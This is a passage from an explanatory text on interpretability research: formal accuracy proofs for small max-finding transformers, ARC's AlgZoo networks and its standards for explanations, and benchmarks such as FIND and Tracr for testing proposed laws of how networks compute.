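The main networks were 151 one-layer transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. Close study of one network showed that it gives larger numbers more attention and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 10, 20, 29, 30, the number 30 therefore gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 29 gets nearly all the rest. Checking that the other 150 networks worked the same way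 is a good example of repeating a result across random starts.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The table shows three of the 102 versions tried.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
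| Check only simple inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the law for attention | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second method relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler versions of an input, it must also be right on the input itself. For 10, 20, 30, 25, the simpler versions include 10, 10, 30, 25 and 20, 20, 30, 25. Each has the same largest and last numbers as the original and at most one other value, so there are far fewer simpler inputs than full ones.

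The third method takes even less computation because it replaces parts of the network with short approximations. For whatever an approximation leaves out, the proof must use the worst possible value, so the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70 per cent even though the networks are almost always right. In one version that used little computation and lacked the refinements that tighten the estimates, the guaranteed accuracy was only 0.0003 per cent. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one.

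Among proofs that required similar amounts of computation, the guarantee was tighter for networks that followed the attention law more closely, so a proof can help grade a law. But a weak guarantee may come from a wrong law or from a right law with pessimistic estimates, and we can't tell which from the guarantee alone. A strong guarantee is not evidence for a law either, because running the network on every input gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding. The networks were also very simple, with attention but no MLP layers, which do much of the computation in a language model. Gross and colleagues say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

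### Networks for practising on

To measure how often a test accepts wrong laws or rejects right ones, researchers need networks whose laws they already know. Tracr, which converts RASP programs into transformer weights, can supply them. A researcher could run the test on the true program and several slightly altered versions to see whether it accepts only the true one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* takes a similar approach to circuits. It proposes statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. It applies these tests to six published circuits, some of them built into the model by hand. A test that works on hand-built networks may still fail on trained ones.

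*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offers trained networks small enough to study completely. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Beyond a good fit, ARC asks that an explanation let someone calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as they could estimate it by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

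ARC estimated the error rate of a recurrent network with ten weights that compares two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The network's output is made up of straight-line pieces. The answer is always right in all but two of them, where a tiny mismatch between two coefficients determines how often it is wrong. An accurate estimate takes a handful of operations, while random testing would need tens of thousands of examples.

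ARC also applies a stricter standard, which resembles description length. This standard adds up the coincidences an explanation relies on and compares the total with the amount of selection training must have done. For the ten-weight network, the total is 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for four comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for the two close matches. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection, so the explanation leaves little of that selection unexplained.

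The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights, finds the second-largest of ten numbers, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC found short formulas for five of its 16 hidden activations. One is approximately the largest number before the latest one, or zero if they are all negative:

$$h_2 \approx \max(0, x_0, \ldots, x_{t-2})$$

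Other activations equal the largest number with one position left out, minus the latest number. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the remaining 11 activations are unexplained, and the approximation errors add up, so the formulas do not estimate the trained network's accuracy well. Several correct local laws can therefore fail to explain even a very small network.

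In the discussion *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, one reader continued the work by fitting four of the hidden activations with weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The weights depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The fit is good overall but weaker for some groups of inputs. Another reader found that setting every number except the two largest to zero raises the network's accuracy to 100 per cent.

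The network's mistakes must therefore depend on the eight smaller numbers. A law that uses only the two largest could match every correct answer, and so agree with the network 95.3 per cent of the time, but predict none of its mistakes. A researcher could test for this by keeping the two largest numbers fixed, changing the others, and checking whether the law predicts when the network's answer changes.

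### When language models propose the formulas

Language models can also propose laws and design experiments to test them. FIND, a benchmark released in 2023, was built partly to test this ability. It contains functions that resemble components of neural networks, each with a known description. Some follow a different rule over a small range of inputs. In the original experiments, a language model chose inputs and revised its description as it saw the outputs. It often described the overall behaviour correctly but missed local details, an error that an average score hides. FIND tests only whether a model can describe a function from its inputs and outputs, not whether it can find the right variables inside a network or whether a network uses the law.

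The eight steps above matter more when a program proposes the laws, because it can run thousands of searches overnight. The researcher should record every search and keep the final test data where the program cannot access them. Training some of the networks on invented rules would show whether the program is only reproducing textbook formulas.

A second model could act as an adversary, searching for ordinary inputs on which the formula and the network disagree. Redwood Research suggests a similar check for causal scrubbing, in which an adversary makes an explanation more specific in whatever way changes the result the most. This would expose anything important that the original explanation left out. If the second model finds no disagreements, that is stronger evidence for the formula than passing the same number of random tests, provided that the model has already shown it can find the errors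 in formulas known to be wrong.
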